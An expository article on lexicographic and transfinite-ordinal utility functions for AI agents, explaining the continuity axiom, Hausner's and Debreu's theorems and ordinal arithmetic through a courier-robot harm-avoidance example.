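# Lexicographic and Ordinal-Valued Utility Functions for AI Agents

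## Utility functions, lotteries and the continuity axiom

A utility function assigns a value to each possible outcome of an agent's choices. The agent prefers the option with the higher value, or the higher expected value when chance plays a part. Economists, decision theorists and designers of AI agents nearly always use real numbers for these values. This matters to anyone who wants an agent to avoid some harm whatever the reward for causing it, because any real-valued penalty is finite and a large enough reward outweighs it.

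Lexicographic and ordinal-valued utility functions are two attempts to remove this exchange rate. A lexicographic utility function gives each outcome a list of numbers in order of priority, and the agent compares outcomes on a later number only when they tie exactly on all the earlier ones. An ordinal-valued utility function takes its values from the transfinite ordinals, a number system that continues past the whole numbers into infinite ones. Both give up the continuity axiom, an assumption of the standard theory of rational choice, and it is hard to judge what they gain or lose without knowing what the axiom does in that theory.

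### Preferences over lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) introduces the standard theory with three holiday destinations. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Any three ascending numbers assigned to Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent this ranking, whether they are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 500. The ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

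Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found the missing information in choices under risk. A lottery, in their sense, is a probability distribution over outcomes. Offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Its utility is then 3/4, the same as the lottery's expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

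EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes that lottery L can produce and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities.

### The four axioms and the theorem

All this assumes that the traveller evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a justification for doing so in the 1940s, based on four conditions on preferences alone. Below, p, q and r are lotteries, a sure outcome is a lottery with only one possible result, and αp + (1 − α)r is the mixture that yields p with probability α and r otherwise.

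- Completeness: for any p and q, the agent finds p at least as good as q, or q at least as good as p, or both.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: for any α above 0, p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

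Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, though it may be indifferent between them. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana, which satisfies the axiom. Someone who cannot compare justice with mercy at all violates it. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump", in which an agent swaps A for B and B for C, then pays to swap C for A. It ends up with what it had at the start, less the payment.

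Independence is more disputed. It implies that an agent that prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The French economist Maurice Allais found choices in which many people break this rule. In a version with a hundred numbered tickets, people tend to prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Both options pay $2,400 on the same 66 tickets. If those tickets pay nothing instead, the choice is between 34 tickets for $2,400 and 33 for $2,500. Many people then switch to the $2,500 gamble, although only the part common to both options has changed. Lexicographic utilities don't accommodate Allais's choices, because they keep independence and drop continuity.

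The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a real-valued function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. A proof sketch for a finite set of outcomes shows where continuity is needed. The worst outcome is assigned utility 0 and the best utility 1. For every outcome x in between, continuity guarantees that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as x, and u(x) is defined as the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence then allows x to be replaced by its matching gamble in any lottery. After all the replacements, each lottery reduces to an overall chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility. Without continuity, x might have no matching gamble and therefore no utility on this scale.

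The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying every utility by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A utility of −1,000,000 therefore has no meaning on its own, but the ratio between two differences in utility does, such as the loss from a harm against the gain from a reward. If a designer multiplies the penalty and every reward by a thousand, the agent's preferences stay the same.

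The theorem is relevant to AI agents mainly through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward that it receives as it acts. Bowling and colleagues apply the four axioms to preferences over whole histories of observations and actions, and can then define the reward for a step as the change in utility that the step brings. They need a fifth axiom, about delay, to make the reward depend only on the latest step. Conversely, anyone who specifies a goal as the expected sum of a single numerical reward implicitly accepts continuity.

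### What continuity demands

If someone prefers having $10 to going without it, and going without it to dying, the continuity axiom requires a break-even probability of death at which crossing a street to get the $10 is exactly as good as staying put. At any lower probability, crossing is better. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. But the *Decision Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a minuscule chance of being killed by a car.

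The example shows that people's behaviour often fits continuity better than their statements do. It doesn't show that refusing every such gamble would be irrational. For an artificial agent, the question is instead which gambles its designers want it to refuse.

Consider a courier robot with a choice of two routes. Route A earns 10 with no chance of harm. Route B earns R and, with probability 0.001, also causes a specified harm. The designers set a penalty of 1,000,000 for the harm and let the robot maximise expected utility. Route A is worth 10. Route B is worth R − 0.001 × 1,000,000, or R − 1,000, so the robot takes route B once R exceeds 1,010. If the designers find this too low, they can raise the penalty:

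| Penalty for the harm | Expected penalty on route B | Robot takes route B once R exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,010 |

For any finite penalty L, the threshold is 10 + 0.001 × L, so a larger L raises the threshold but never removes it. That may be enough where the designers know an upper bound on R and a lower bound on the probability of harm, but the formula doesn't include these bounds.

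Holding the reward fixed and varying the probability brings the case closer to the dropped banknote. With R at 20 and the penalty at 1,000,000, the two routes are equally good when the chance of harm is 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. At any lower probability, the robot accepts the risk of harm for an extra 10 in reward.

Suppose the designers object that no extra earnings should offset the harm, because it is infinitely worse than anything else the robot could cause. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) turn this idea into an axiom they call Safety First. Let p and q be any two lotteries over safe outcomes, meaning outcomes other than the infinitely bad one. The axiom requires that a lottery that yields the bad outcome with any probability ε above zero, and p otherwise, is worse than q, however good p is and however bad q is. For the courier, a trillion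 in earnings with a one-in-a-trillion chance of the harm would be worse than a safe trip that earned nothing.

An agent with such preferences cannot satisfy continuity. Let p be earning R without the harm and q earning 10 without the harm, with R above 10, and let r be the infinitely bad outcome. Then p is better than q and q is better than r, so continuity requires a mixture of p and r that is exactly as good as q. But every mixture that gives r any chance is worse than q, and the only other mixture is p itself, which is better than q, so no mixture is exactly as good as q. On the scale from the proof of the theorem, with r at 0 and the best outcome at 1, every safe outcome would have to be at 1, so the scale could not distinguish a trip that earns the robot 10 from one that earns it 1,000.

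The philosopher Larry Temkin argued that it is hard to reject continuity for the worst harms while keeping it for smaller losses. As Jensen (2012) reconstructs the argument in *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom*, Temkin takes a long sequence of outcomes, each worse than the last, and assumes continuity only in "easy" cases, where the possible loss is small. He adds transitivity and a substitution principle, which allows equally good prospects to be exchanged inside a lottery. From these he derives continuity for the extreme case, in which a slight gain compensates for a risk of the worst outcome in the sequence. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, found a flaw in Temkin's derivation and gave a better proof of the same result, but cautioned that it is less clear what to conclude from it.

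A break-even gamble between neighbouring outcomes fixes a finite ratio between one step down the sequence and the next, and the product of finitely many finite ratios is finite. If every step is a hundred times as bad as the step before it, then after ten such multiplications the loss is 10²⁰ times the first one, which is enormous but still finite. Designers who want the courier's harm to be infinitely worse than a trivial mishap, and who also want to keep transitivity and independence, therefore have to accept a break somewhere between the two, where no finite ratio exists between one step and the next, though they may have good grounds for putting it in a particular place.

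The break destroys what mathematicians call the Archimedean property. A system of values is Archimedean if, for all positive amounts a and b, there is a whole number n such that n × a is greater than b. The real numbers have this property. To connect this with continuity, let a be the gain from moving from q up to p, and b the loss from falling from q to r. If n × a is greater than b, then a lottery with n chances of p to one chance of r is better than q, because its expected gain over q is (n × a − b)/(n + 1), which is positive. For the courier with R at 20, a is 10 and b is 999,990, so n = 100,000 is enough. In a non-Archimedean system, some amounts are infinitely larger than others, and if b is infinitely larger than a, no n is enough.

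The theorem's utilities are real numbers, so none can be infinite. The *Normative Theories* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the difficulty to Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that any chance of an infinitely good afterlife outweighs all finite considerations. It describes several proposals that keep the rule of maximising expected utility but change the values it uses. Some allow infinite numbers. Others use ranked lists, and Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that completeness, transitivity and independence are sufficient for representing preferences this way.

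### Three senses of "ordinal"

In economics, an ordinal utility function records only a ranking, like the traveller's 0, 1 and 500. Any other numbers in the same order would do equally well, so the function can rank a penalty but not measure its size, and expected values of ordinal utilities in this sense are meaningless. For example, an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10, which the ranking permits, raises the second average to 5 and reverses the comparison.

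In reinforcement learning, "ordinal" has a related use, for agents that learn from the order of rewards and not their size. The motive is similar to the worry of the courier's designers. In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) describe a medical system in which no number of cured patients should average out one death, and say that numerical rewards would have to be infinite to rule this out. They replace the numbers with reward levels ranked from 1 to n. Their algorithm records how often each action leads to each level and favours the action with the better chance of beating the alternatives, counting a tie as half a win. On standard test problems, it performed comparably to its numerical counterparts in a number of cases.

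Ranking alone, however, does not protect against a rare disaster. If the courier's harm is at level 1, a safe trip earning 10 is at level 2 and a harmless trip earning R is at level 3, then route B beats route A with probability 0.999, and the robot takes route B as soon as R is above 10. Even the modest penalty of 1,000,000 would have kept it on route A until R reached 1,010. Zap and colleagues mention that one can add a policy of avoiding the lowest level altogether, but the protection then comes from that rule and not from the ordinal scale.

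From here on, "ordinal" has its set-theoretic meaning of a number that marks a position in a well-ordered sequence. A sequence is well-ordered if every non-empty collection of its positions has a first member. The ordinals begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first transfinite ordinal, ω, comes after all of these, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. A utility function with ordinal values does more than rank outcomes, because ordinals have their own arithmetic. They are also non-Archimedean, because no finite number of tens adds up to ω.

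## Utilities with ranked components

Words in a dictionary follow the order of their first letters, and later letters matter only between words that share all the earlier ones. The lexicographic order applies the same rule to lists of numbers. Let u = (u₁, …, u_d) and v = (v₁, …, v_d) be two lists of d real numbers. Then u ranks above v if, for some position k,

u₁ = v₁, …, uₖ₋₁ = vₖ₋₁ and uₖ > vₖ.

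A lexicographic utility function assigns each outcome a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a tier, and position 1 is the top tier. The agent compares outcomes by the top tier first and uses lower tiers, in order, only to break ties, so (1, 0) ranks above (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 7) ranks above (1, 5). To compare lotteries, the agent averages each tier separately and prefers the lottery whose list of expected utilities ranks higher.

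### Adding, averaging and the courier

Averaging involves adding lists and multiplying them by probabilities, so the order has to survive both operations. It does. If u ranks above v, then u + w ranks above v + w for any list w, because adding w to both sides leaves the difference in every tier as it was. Multiplying both lists by the same positive number changes the size of these differences but not their signs, so the highest tier with a difference still favours u. (A negative multiplier reverses the order, as it does for ordinary numbers.)

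The independence axiom holds because mixing two lotteries p and q with the same third lottery r multiplies both expected lists by α and adds the same list to each, so p and q keep their ranking. An agent with a lexicographic utility function therefore satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. If two or more tiers affect its preferences, it violates only continuity.

The courier robot's top tier is harm avoided, scored 1 for a trip without the harm and 0 for a trip with it. The lower tier is earnings. R, the earnings on route B, is now a million, and two more routes, C and D, help show how the tiers interact.

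| Route | Chance of harm | Earnings | Expected list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | (1, 10) |
| B | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | (0.999, 1,000,000) |
| C | 0.001 | 50 | (0.999, 50) |
| D | 0.0009 | 0 | (0.9991, 0) |

The robot ranks A first, then D, then B, then C. No value of R would move B above A. The robot prefers D to B, giving up a million to reduce the chance of harm by one in ten thousand. Earnings affect only the ranking of B and C, which have exactly the same chance of harm. Such ties may be rare in practice.

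Economists have studied almost the same design for investors. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe a model by John Chipman in which the top tier is 0 for ruin, such as bankruptcy, and 1 for any other level of wealth, while the lower tier rises with wealth. The investor first minimises the probability of ruin, then maximises expected wealth among gambles with equal probabilities of ruin. Chipman also considered a top tier for reaching a target level of wealth, and offered it as an explanation of why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Blume and his co-authors observe more generally that a lexicographic utility can represent any preference that depends on whether a constraint is met. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean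 Utilities*, use this to rank an instruction to shut down above an AI agent's other tasks.

### Why a single number cannot preserve the order

Lists cannot always be turned back into ordinary utilities by assigning each one a single real number. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no such assignment preserves the lexicographic order on all pairs of real numbers, even if the agent never faces any risk.

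No real-valued function f can represent the lexicographic ranking of pairs of real numbers, with f(a) greater than f(b) exactly when a ranks above b. If such an f existed, then for every real number x, f(x, 0) would be less than f(x, 1), because (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0). Each x would therefore have an interval of real numbers between these two values. If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) ranks above (x, 1), so the interval for x′ would lie entirely above the interval for x, and no two intervals would overlap. Every interval contains a rational number, so choosing one from each would give every real number a different rational number. This is impossible, because Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than rational ones.

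Shakerinava and colleagues point out that a square contains exactly as many points as a line, so one could give every pair a different real number. But those numbers couldn't all be in the right order.

By contrast, lists of real numbers compared lexicographically can represent any complete and transitive preference over any set of riskless options. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel cite this general result from Chipman. The lists may have to be transfinite, with more positions than there are whole numbers.

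### Ranking outcomes and ranking lotteries

Debreu's proof depends on the top tier taking a continuum of values. If it takes only whole-number values, there are no more intervals than rational numbers, and a suitable function does exist. Let n be the top tier, perhaps the number of people that a rescue robot saves, and let y be any real number in the lower tier. Define

f(n, y) = n + arctan(y)/π.

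The arctangent increases with y but stays between −π/2 and π/2, so the second term stays between −1/2 and 1/2. For a fixed n, a higher y gives a higher f, but no difference in y can outweigh a difference in n. The function therefore ranks all sure outcomes as the lexicographic order does.

The expected value of f, however, does not rank lotteries correctly. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure (0, 10) and a gamble that gives (1, 0) with 10% probability and (0, 0) otherwise. The sure outcome has f = arctan(10)/π, or about 0.468, and the gamble has an expected f of 0.1. An agent that maximises expected f therefore takes the sure outcome and gives up a 10% chance of saving someone. Lexicographic expected utility compares (0, 10) with (0.1, 0), so an agent that uses it takes the gamble.

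Replacing the arctangent with something flatter would not solve the problem. Any real-valued function g that ranks the three outcomes correctly places g(0, 10) strictly between g(0, 0) and g(1, 0). The agent then refuses the gamble whenever the chance of (1, 0) is below

[g(0, 10) − g(0, 0)] / [g(1, 0) − g(0, 0)],

which is always above zero. With the arctangent, this threshold is 46.8%. A flatter function lowers it but can't remove it.

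For the courier, the arctangent is a very poor safeguard. If the designers use harm avoided + arctan(earnings)/π as a single utility, the robot ranks every harmless trip above every harmful one, yet it takes route B, with its 0.001 chance of harm, once R exceeds about 10.33. With the penalty of 1,000,000, it stayed on route A until R passed 1,010. The arctangent also changes how the robot treats financial risk. Among harmless trips, it prefers a sure 10 to a coin flip between 0 and 100, although the flip has higher expected earnings.

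A computer can store only finitely many different numbers, so Debreu's theorem doesn't apply to the lists in a real machine. One could number all the possible lists from lowest to highest. The difficulty with lotteries remains, and it matters more for an agent that acts under risk.

### Hausner's theorem

Hausner's 1954 theorem shows that preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if a lexicographic utility function, averaged tier by tier, represents them. Ranked lists can therefore describe every way an agent can violate continuity while satisfying the other three axioms. The case with a single tier is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in which continuity also holds.

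Blume and his co-authors sketch a proof for a finite number n of outcomes. The courier example gives a version that can be drawn in two dimensions. It has three outcomes: the harm, a safe trip earning 10 and a safe trip earning 1,000. A point (h, t) represents any change from one lottery to another, where h is the change in the probability of harm and t is the change in the probability of earning 1,000. The probability of earning 10 changes by -h - t. By the independence axiom, whether a change is an improvement doesn't depend on the lottery it starts from. Any positive multiple of an improvement is also an improvement, and so is the sum of two improvements.

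For this robot, (h, t) is an improvement if h is negative, whatever t is, or if h is zero and t is positive. On the graph, the improvements fill the half-plane to the left of the vertical axis and the upper half of the axis. The axis is the only straight line through the origin with no improvements on one side of it, so distance to its left gives the top tier, which is the reduction in the probability of harm. The remaining improvements lie on the axis, where h is zero, and all have positive t, so t gives the lower tier.

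If the robot had a finite penalty instead, the dividing line would slope, and the robot would be indifferent to trading harm for earnings along it. No improvements would lie on the line, so one tier would be enough. The general proof repeats the same step, which is to find a flat boundary with all the improvements on one side or on the boundary itself, take the next tier from it, and move on to the improvements on the boundary. Each step reduces the dimension by at least one, and lotteries over n outcomes have n − 1 dimensions, so there are at most n − 1 tiers.

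Some economists consider continuity, the missing axiom, the least natural of the four. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel report Marcel Richter's suggestion that theorists may assume it more for mathematical convenience than because behaviour supports it. Hausner's theorem shows that most of expected utility theory holds without continuity.

The theorem does not cover every rule that ranks its criteria. Itzhak Gilboa, for example, proposed a rule that first compares each option's worst possible result and then uses a combination of worst case and expected utility. He offered it to explain Allais's choices, and it weakens independence as well as continuity. For the courier, a route with a 0.001 chance of harm and a route with a 0.5 chance would tie on the first comparison because they have the same worst case, whereas a top tier of expected harm separates them.

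### How many tiers are needed

Designers seldom have a fixed, finite list of outcomes. Earnings could be any amount, and an agent's history could have any length. When the set of outcomes is infinite, a finite number of tiers is no longer guaranteed to be enough, though it still can be. The courier, for example, needs only two tiers however finely it measures its earnings.

Suppose an agent cares only about how many times an alarm sounds. It prefers the lottery with the higher probability of no alarm. If these probabilities are equal, it prefers the higher probability of exactly one alarm, then of exactly two, and so on. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence. Going from one alarm to none is infinitely more valuable to the agent than going from two to one, which is infinitely more valuable than going from three to two, and the series never ends. In a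 list of d numbers, the size of an improvement depends on the highest tier it changes, and two improvements with the same highest tier have a finite ratio. So d tiers allow at most d improvements that are each infinitely smaller than the last, and no finite list can represent this agent's preferences.

Recent work on AI agents sometimes overlooks this. Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with a finite number of tiers for any set of outcomes. They then extend it to agents that experience sequences of events, adding an axiom of memorylessness. Under this axiom, placing the same event before two lotteries over future sequences leaves their ranking unchanged, unless the event makes everything after it irrelevant. The alarm preferences satisfy the axiom, because one extra alarm at the start moves every probability one place along the series. They are therefore also a counterexample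 to the extended theorem, which needs another assumption. The error does not affect Shakerinava and colleagues' result for a single infinitely bad outcome, because they assume continuity among the safe outcomes, which allows only two tiers.

Older papers are more careful about the number of tiers. *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) describes Hausner's general result as infinite-dimensional and notes that Hausner's method shows only that the number of tiers is finite when the space of lotteries has finite dimension. For infinite sets of outcomes, the result is related to Hahn's embedding theorem on ordered groups. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) gives a more direct derivation. Fishburn sorted the intervals between worse and better lotteries into classes, showed that these classes account for the hierarchy of tiers, and used an extra axiom to make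 the number of tiers finite.

Nakamura objected that Fishburn's extra axiom does not refer directly to the agent's preferences, and he replaced it with one that does. The two-tier version concerns four lotteries w, x, y and z, each worse than the one before. If any chance of w, however small, with y otherwise, is better than x, then the drop from w to x is infinitely larger than the drop from x to y. In every such case, the axiom requires some mixture of x and z to be worse than y, so that the drop from y to z is not infinitely smaller than the drop from x to y. The version for n tiers allows at most n successive drops that are each infinitely smaller than the last. Preferences satisfy this axiom, along with completeness, transitivity and independence, exactly when n tiers or fewer can represent them. With n = 1, the axiom amounts to continuity.

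Designers can use this to check a specification. A specification with two tiers has a single break in its scale of values, so any two values on the same side of the break must have a finite exchange rate. For the courier, a scratched door and a lost parcel would each need a price in earnings, unless the designers add a third tier or count these losses as part of the harm.

### What the lower numbers mean

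Ranked utilities allow more freedom than the positive multiplier and added constant of an ordinary utility function. With two tiers, the lists (u₁, u₂) and (u₁′, u₂′) represent the same preferences if and only if

u₁′ = a·u₁ + b
u₂′ = c·u₁ + d·u₂ + e,

where a and d are positive and b, c and e can be any real numbers. Mathematicians call such a transformation lower triangular, because in matrix form every entry above the diagonal is zero. A lower tier can absorb any multiple of a higher one, positive or negative, but a higher tier can't absorb any part of a lower one.

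Suppose the courier's designers add 500 × harm avoided to the earnings tier. Route A changes from (1, 10) to (1, 510), and route B from (0.999, R) to (0.999, R + 499.5). Route A still wins on the top tier. Routes B and C have the same chance of harm, so both gain 499.5 and the gap between them on the earnings tier stays the same. No choice changes, and none would change if the designers subtracted the term instead of adding it.

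The reverse operation, adding even a tiny multiple of a lower tier to a higher one, restores the exchange rate and removes the protection. If the designers add 0.0001 × earnings to the top tier, route A scores 1.001 there and route B scores 0.999 + 0.0001 × R. At R = 20 the routes tie in the top tier and route B wins on earnings. At any higher R, route B wins in the top tier.

Values in a lower tier can therefore be compared only between options that tie on every tier above it. In Chipman's model, ruin has the value −1 in the wealth tier, but −1,000 or 1,000 would lead to the same choices. The wealth tier compares only gambles with the same probability of ruin, so changing the value would raise or lower both by the same amount. Likewise, a designer who includes a finite fine for harm in the courier's earnings tier as a second safeguard gets no extra protection as long as the top tier works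 as intended.

The same freedom lets a lower tier express some preferences that an ordinary expected utility can't. Nakamura gives the example of an investor who always prefers the gamble with the higher expected return and, when the expected returns are equal, the one with the smaller variance. Variance is not the average of any fixed function of the money received, because it depends on distances from each gamble's own mean. But it equals the average of the squared amounts minus the square of the mean, so between gambles with equal means, the one with the lower average square has the lower variance. Assigning each amount of money x the list (x, −x²) therefore represents the investor's preferences exactly.

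### Ranked probabilities

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) presents a different theory, which ranks probability distributions over the possible states of the world and keeps a single utility function. An agent calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in turn and compares the resulting lists lexicographically. A state that first has positive probability in a later distribution is infinitely less likely than the states in an earlier one, but the agent does not treat it as impossible.

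Their example is a bet on a die. The first distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. Another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. If utility equals money, the lists of expected utilities are (v/6, 0) and (1/6, 1). The bettor prefers the bet on face 1 if v is above 1 and the other bet otherwise, so no value of v makes her indifferent. Neither distribution includes the eight corners, so she ignores them unless a third one does.

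Ranked components are meant to solve a problem with events of probability zero. Suppose a bettor assigns probability zero to a die landing on an edge. In the standard theory, she is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 on face 2 and a bet that pays $1 on face 2 or any edge, although the second never pays less and pays more if the die lands on an edge. Giving the edges a small positive probability would fix this, but she would then accept a smaller gain on a face in exchange for a large enough gain on an edge. This problem matters in game theory, where a player may be almost certain that an opponent will avoid some move but still not want to rule it out entirely.

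The two theories relax continuity in different places. With ranked utilities, some outcomes are infinitely worse than others, and the agent uses ordinary probabilities. With ranked probabilities, some states are infinitely less likely than others, but the agent satisfies continuity within each state, so no outcome there is infinitely better or worse than another. In both theories, the higher levels restrict the lower ones in the same way. Blume et al. show that when the sequence of probability distributions is as short as possible, the first distribution is unique, but earlier distributions can be mixed into later ones.

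Confusing ranked utilities with ranked probabilities would be a serious mistake for the courier. Suppose its designers keep the finite penalty of 1,000,000 but put the harmful accident in a lower distribution because it is extremely unlikely. Route A then has the expected list (10, 10), and route B has (R, R − 1,000,000). The robot takes route B whenever R is above 10, and the penalty counts only when the two routes earn exactly the same. Earnings now take priority over avoiding the harm, the reverse of what happened with ranked utilities.

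Fishburn and LaValle (1998) combined Hausner's theorem with the standard account of subjective probability, which derives an agent's probabilities from its choices. In their theory, an agent has both ranked utilities and its own beliefs about the state of the world. In earlier versions, which Nakamura mentions, the probabilities are matrices.

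## Ordinal numbers as utilities, and how they absorb penalties

A list of tiers can place one value above any amount of another. The transfinite ordinals, which Georg Cantor developed in the 1880s, do this with single numbers. A rescue robot could score ω for each life it saves and a whole number for its earnings. Because ω is greater than every whole number, no finite amount of earnings outweighs a life, and two lives score ω·2, which is greater than ω. This gives the same ranking as a list with two tiers, but the two methods differ when the robot has to add values, deduct a penalty or weigh a risk.

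### Counting past the finite numbers

Each ordinal marks the first position after all the earlier ones. The first ordinal after ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on is ω + ω, or ω·2. The sequence continues with ω·2 + 1, ω·2 + 2 and so on, then ω·3 and later ω·4. The first ordinal after every ω·n, where n is finite, is ω·ω, or ω². Higher powers of ω follow, and there is no largest ordinal.

Every ordinal except 0 is either a successor or a limit. A successor ordinal comes immediately after another ordinal, as 7 comes after 6 and ω + 1 comes after ω. A limit ordinal, such as ω, ω·2 or ω², has no ordinal immediately below it.

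A limit ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor, which matters when counting down. From ω + 1, the first step leads to ω, but the next must jump to some particular whole number, perhaps a trillion, and from there only finitely many steps remain. No countdown through the ordinals can go on forever, because an endless one would form a collection of ordinals with no smallest member, which is impossible since the ordinals are well-ordered.

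An ordinal also measures the length of a well-ordered sequence. The ordinals below 5 are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which form a sequence of length 5. The ordinals below ω are the whole numbers, which form a sequence of length ω.

### Adding and multiplying

The sum α + β is the length of a sequence of length α followed by a sequence of length β. For example, ω + 3 is the length of the sequence of all the whole numbers followed by three more items, a, b and c. This sequence has a last item, c, and the whole numbers do not, so ω + 3 is greater than ω. For 3 + ω, the three items go in front, giving a, b, c, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Renaming these items in order as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on gives the whole numbers again, so 3 + ω = ω.

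An equivalent definition builds the sum up step by step in β:

- α + 0 = α.
- α + (β + 1) = (α + β) + 1.
- If β is a limit ordinal, α + β is the smallest ordinal that is at least α + δ for every δ below β.

By the last rule, 5 + ω is the smallest ordinal that is at least 5, 6, 7 and every later whole number, which is ω. *Well-orderings and ordinals*, a set of lecture notes, traces the asymmetry of addition to the choice to define α + β by recursion on β rather than α. The opposite choice would only reverse the asymmetry, making ω + 5 equal to ω and 5 + ω greater than ω.

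Mathematicians knew of the difficulty before Cantor had a theory. The historical essay *Georg Cantor* recounts that opponents of infinite numbers thought an infinite b would "annihilate" any finite a, since a + b would equal b, whereas adding one positive number to another ought to make a difference. Cantor replied that infinite numbers need not obey the arithmetic of finite ones, and that finite numbers can in any case change infinite ones, because ω + 1 is different from ω. His reply is enough to defend the ordinals as mathematics, but it only partly solves the problem for a designer of utilities, because 1 + ω still equals ω.

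The product α·β is the length of β copies of α placed one after another. Two copies of ω make ω·2, or ω + ω. The product 2·ω is the length of a sequence of pairs, one for each whole number. That sequence is as long as the sequence of whole numbers, so 2·ω = ω. For utilities, the value therefore goes on the left and the number of times it occurs goes on the right. (In 1883 Cantor still wrote the factors in the opposite order, which can confuse readers of older texts.) α·(β + γ) always equals α·β + α·γ, but (β + γ)·α can differ from β·α + γ·α. For example, (1 + 1)·ω is ω, while 1·ω + 1·ω is ω·2.

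### Cantor normal form and the two tiers

Every ordinal above 0 can take the form

ω^β₁·k₁ + ω^β₂·k₂ + … + ω^βₙ·kₙ,

where the exponents are ordinals in descending order and the coefficients k₁ to kₙ are positive whole numbers. This is its Cantor normal form, and each ordinal has only one. An example is ω²·3 + ω·4 + 7, which resembles the decimal number 347 with ω in place of ten and no upper limit on the digits.

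Stanford's *Math 161 Lecture Notes* (2011) prove that the comparison of two ordinals works much as it does for decimals. Write both with the same exponents, using zero coefficients where necessary, and look for the first coefficient that differs. The ordinal with the larger coefficient there is the larger ordinal. The proof rests on the fact that any whole-number multiple of a lower power is less than one copy of a higher power. If γ is less than β and n is a whole number, then

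ω^γ·n < ω^γ·ω = ω^(γ+1) ≤ ω^β.

Raising the coefficient of ω^β by one therefore outweighs any change in the terms after it. This is the lexicographic order again.

Utilities below ω² have only two tiers. A theorem in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, implies that every ordinal below ω² has the form ω·a + b, where a and b are whole numbers. The ordinal ω·a + b is less than ω·c + d exactly when a is less than c, or a equals c and b is less than d. So ω·a + b ranks outcomes just as the list (a, b) does. For example, saving two people and earning 3 is worth ω·2 + 3, which is greater than ω + 1,000,000, the value of saving one person and earning a million. A third tier needs ω², a fourth ω³, and so on.

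The coefficients have to be whole numbers, so the robot's designers must choose a smallest unit of earnings, such as a cent. That restriction also removes one possible reason for using ordinals, because Debreu's theorem doesn't apply to pairs of whole numbers. For example, the real-valued function a + b/(b + 1) puts every ordinal ω·a + b in the right order. Any advantage that ordinals below ω² have over real numbers must therefore come from their arithmetic.

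The arithmetic, however, is not that of lists. Adding two lists gives

(a, b) + (c, d) = (a + c, b + d).

Adding the corresponding ordinals gives

The sum (ω·a + b) + (ω·c + d) equals ω·a + (b + d) if c is 0. If c is above 0, the sum equals ω·(a + c) + d, and b is absorbed.

In the second case b has disappeared.

### The rule for absorption

Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem oaabs* (2004), from another library of computer-checked proofs, covers the case of whole numbers: n + β = β for every whole number n and every infinite ordinal β. The general rule, which Mathlib also proves, is that

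α + β = β exactly when α·ω ≤ β.

To see why, suppose that α·ω is at most β. Then β consists of ω copies of α, possibly followed by a remainder. Placing one more copy of α in front changes nothing, because one copy followed by ω copies is still ω copies. Conversely, suppose that α + β = β. Adding α on the left repeatedly also changes nothing, so α·n + β = β for every whole number n. Hence β is at least α·n for every n, and since α·ω is the smallest ordinal with that property, β is at least α·ω.

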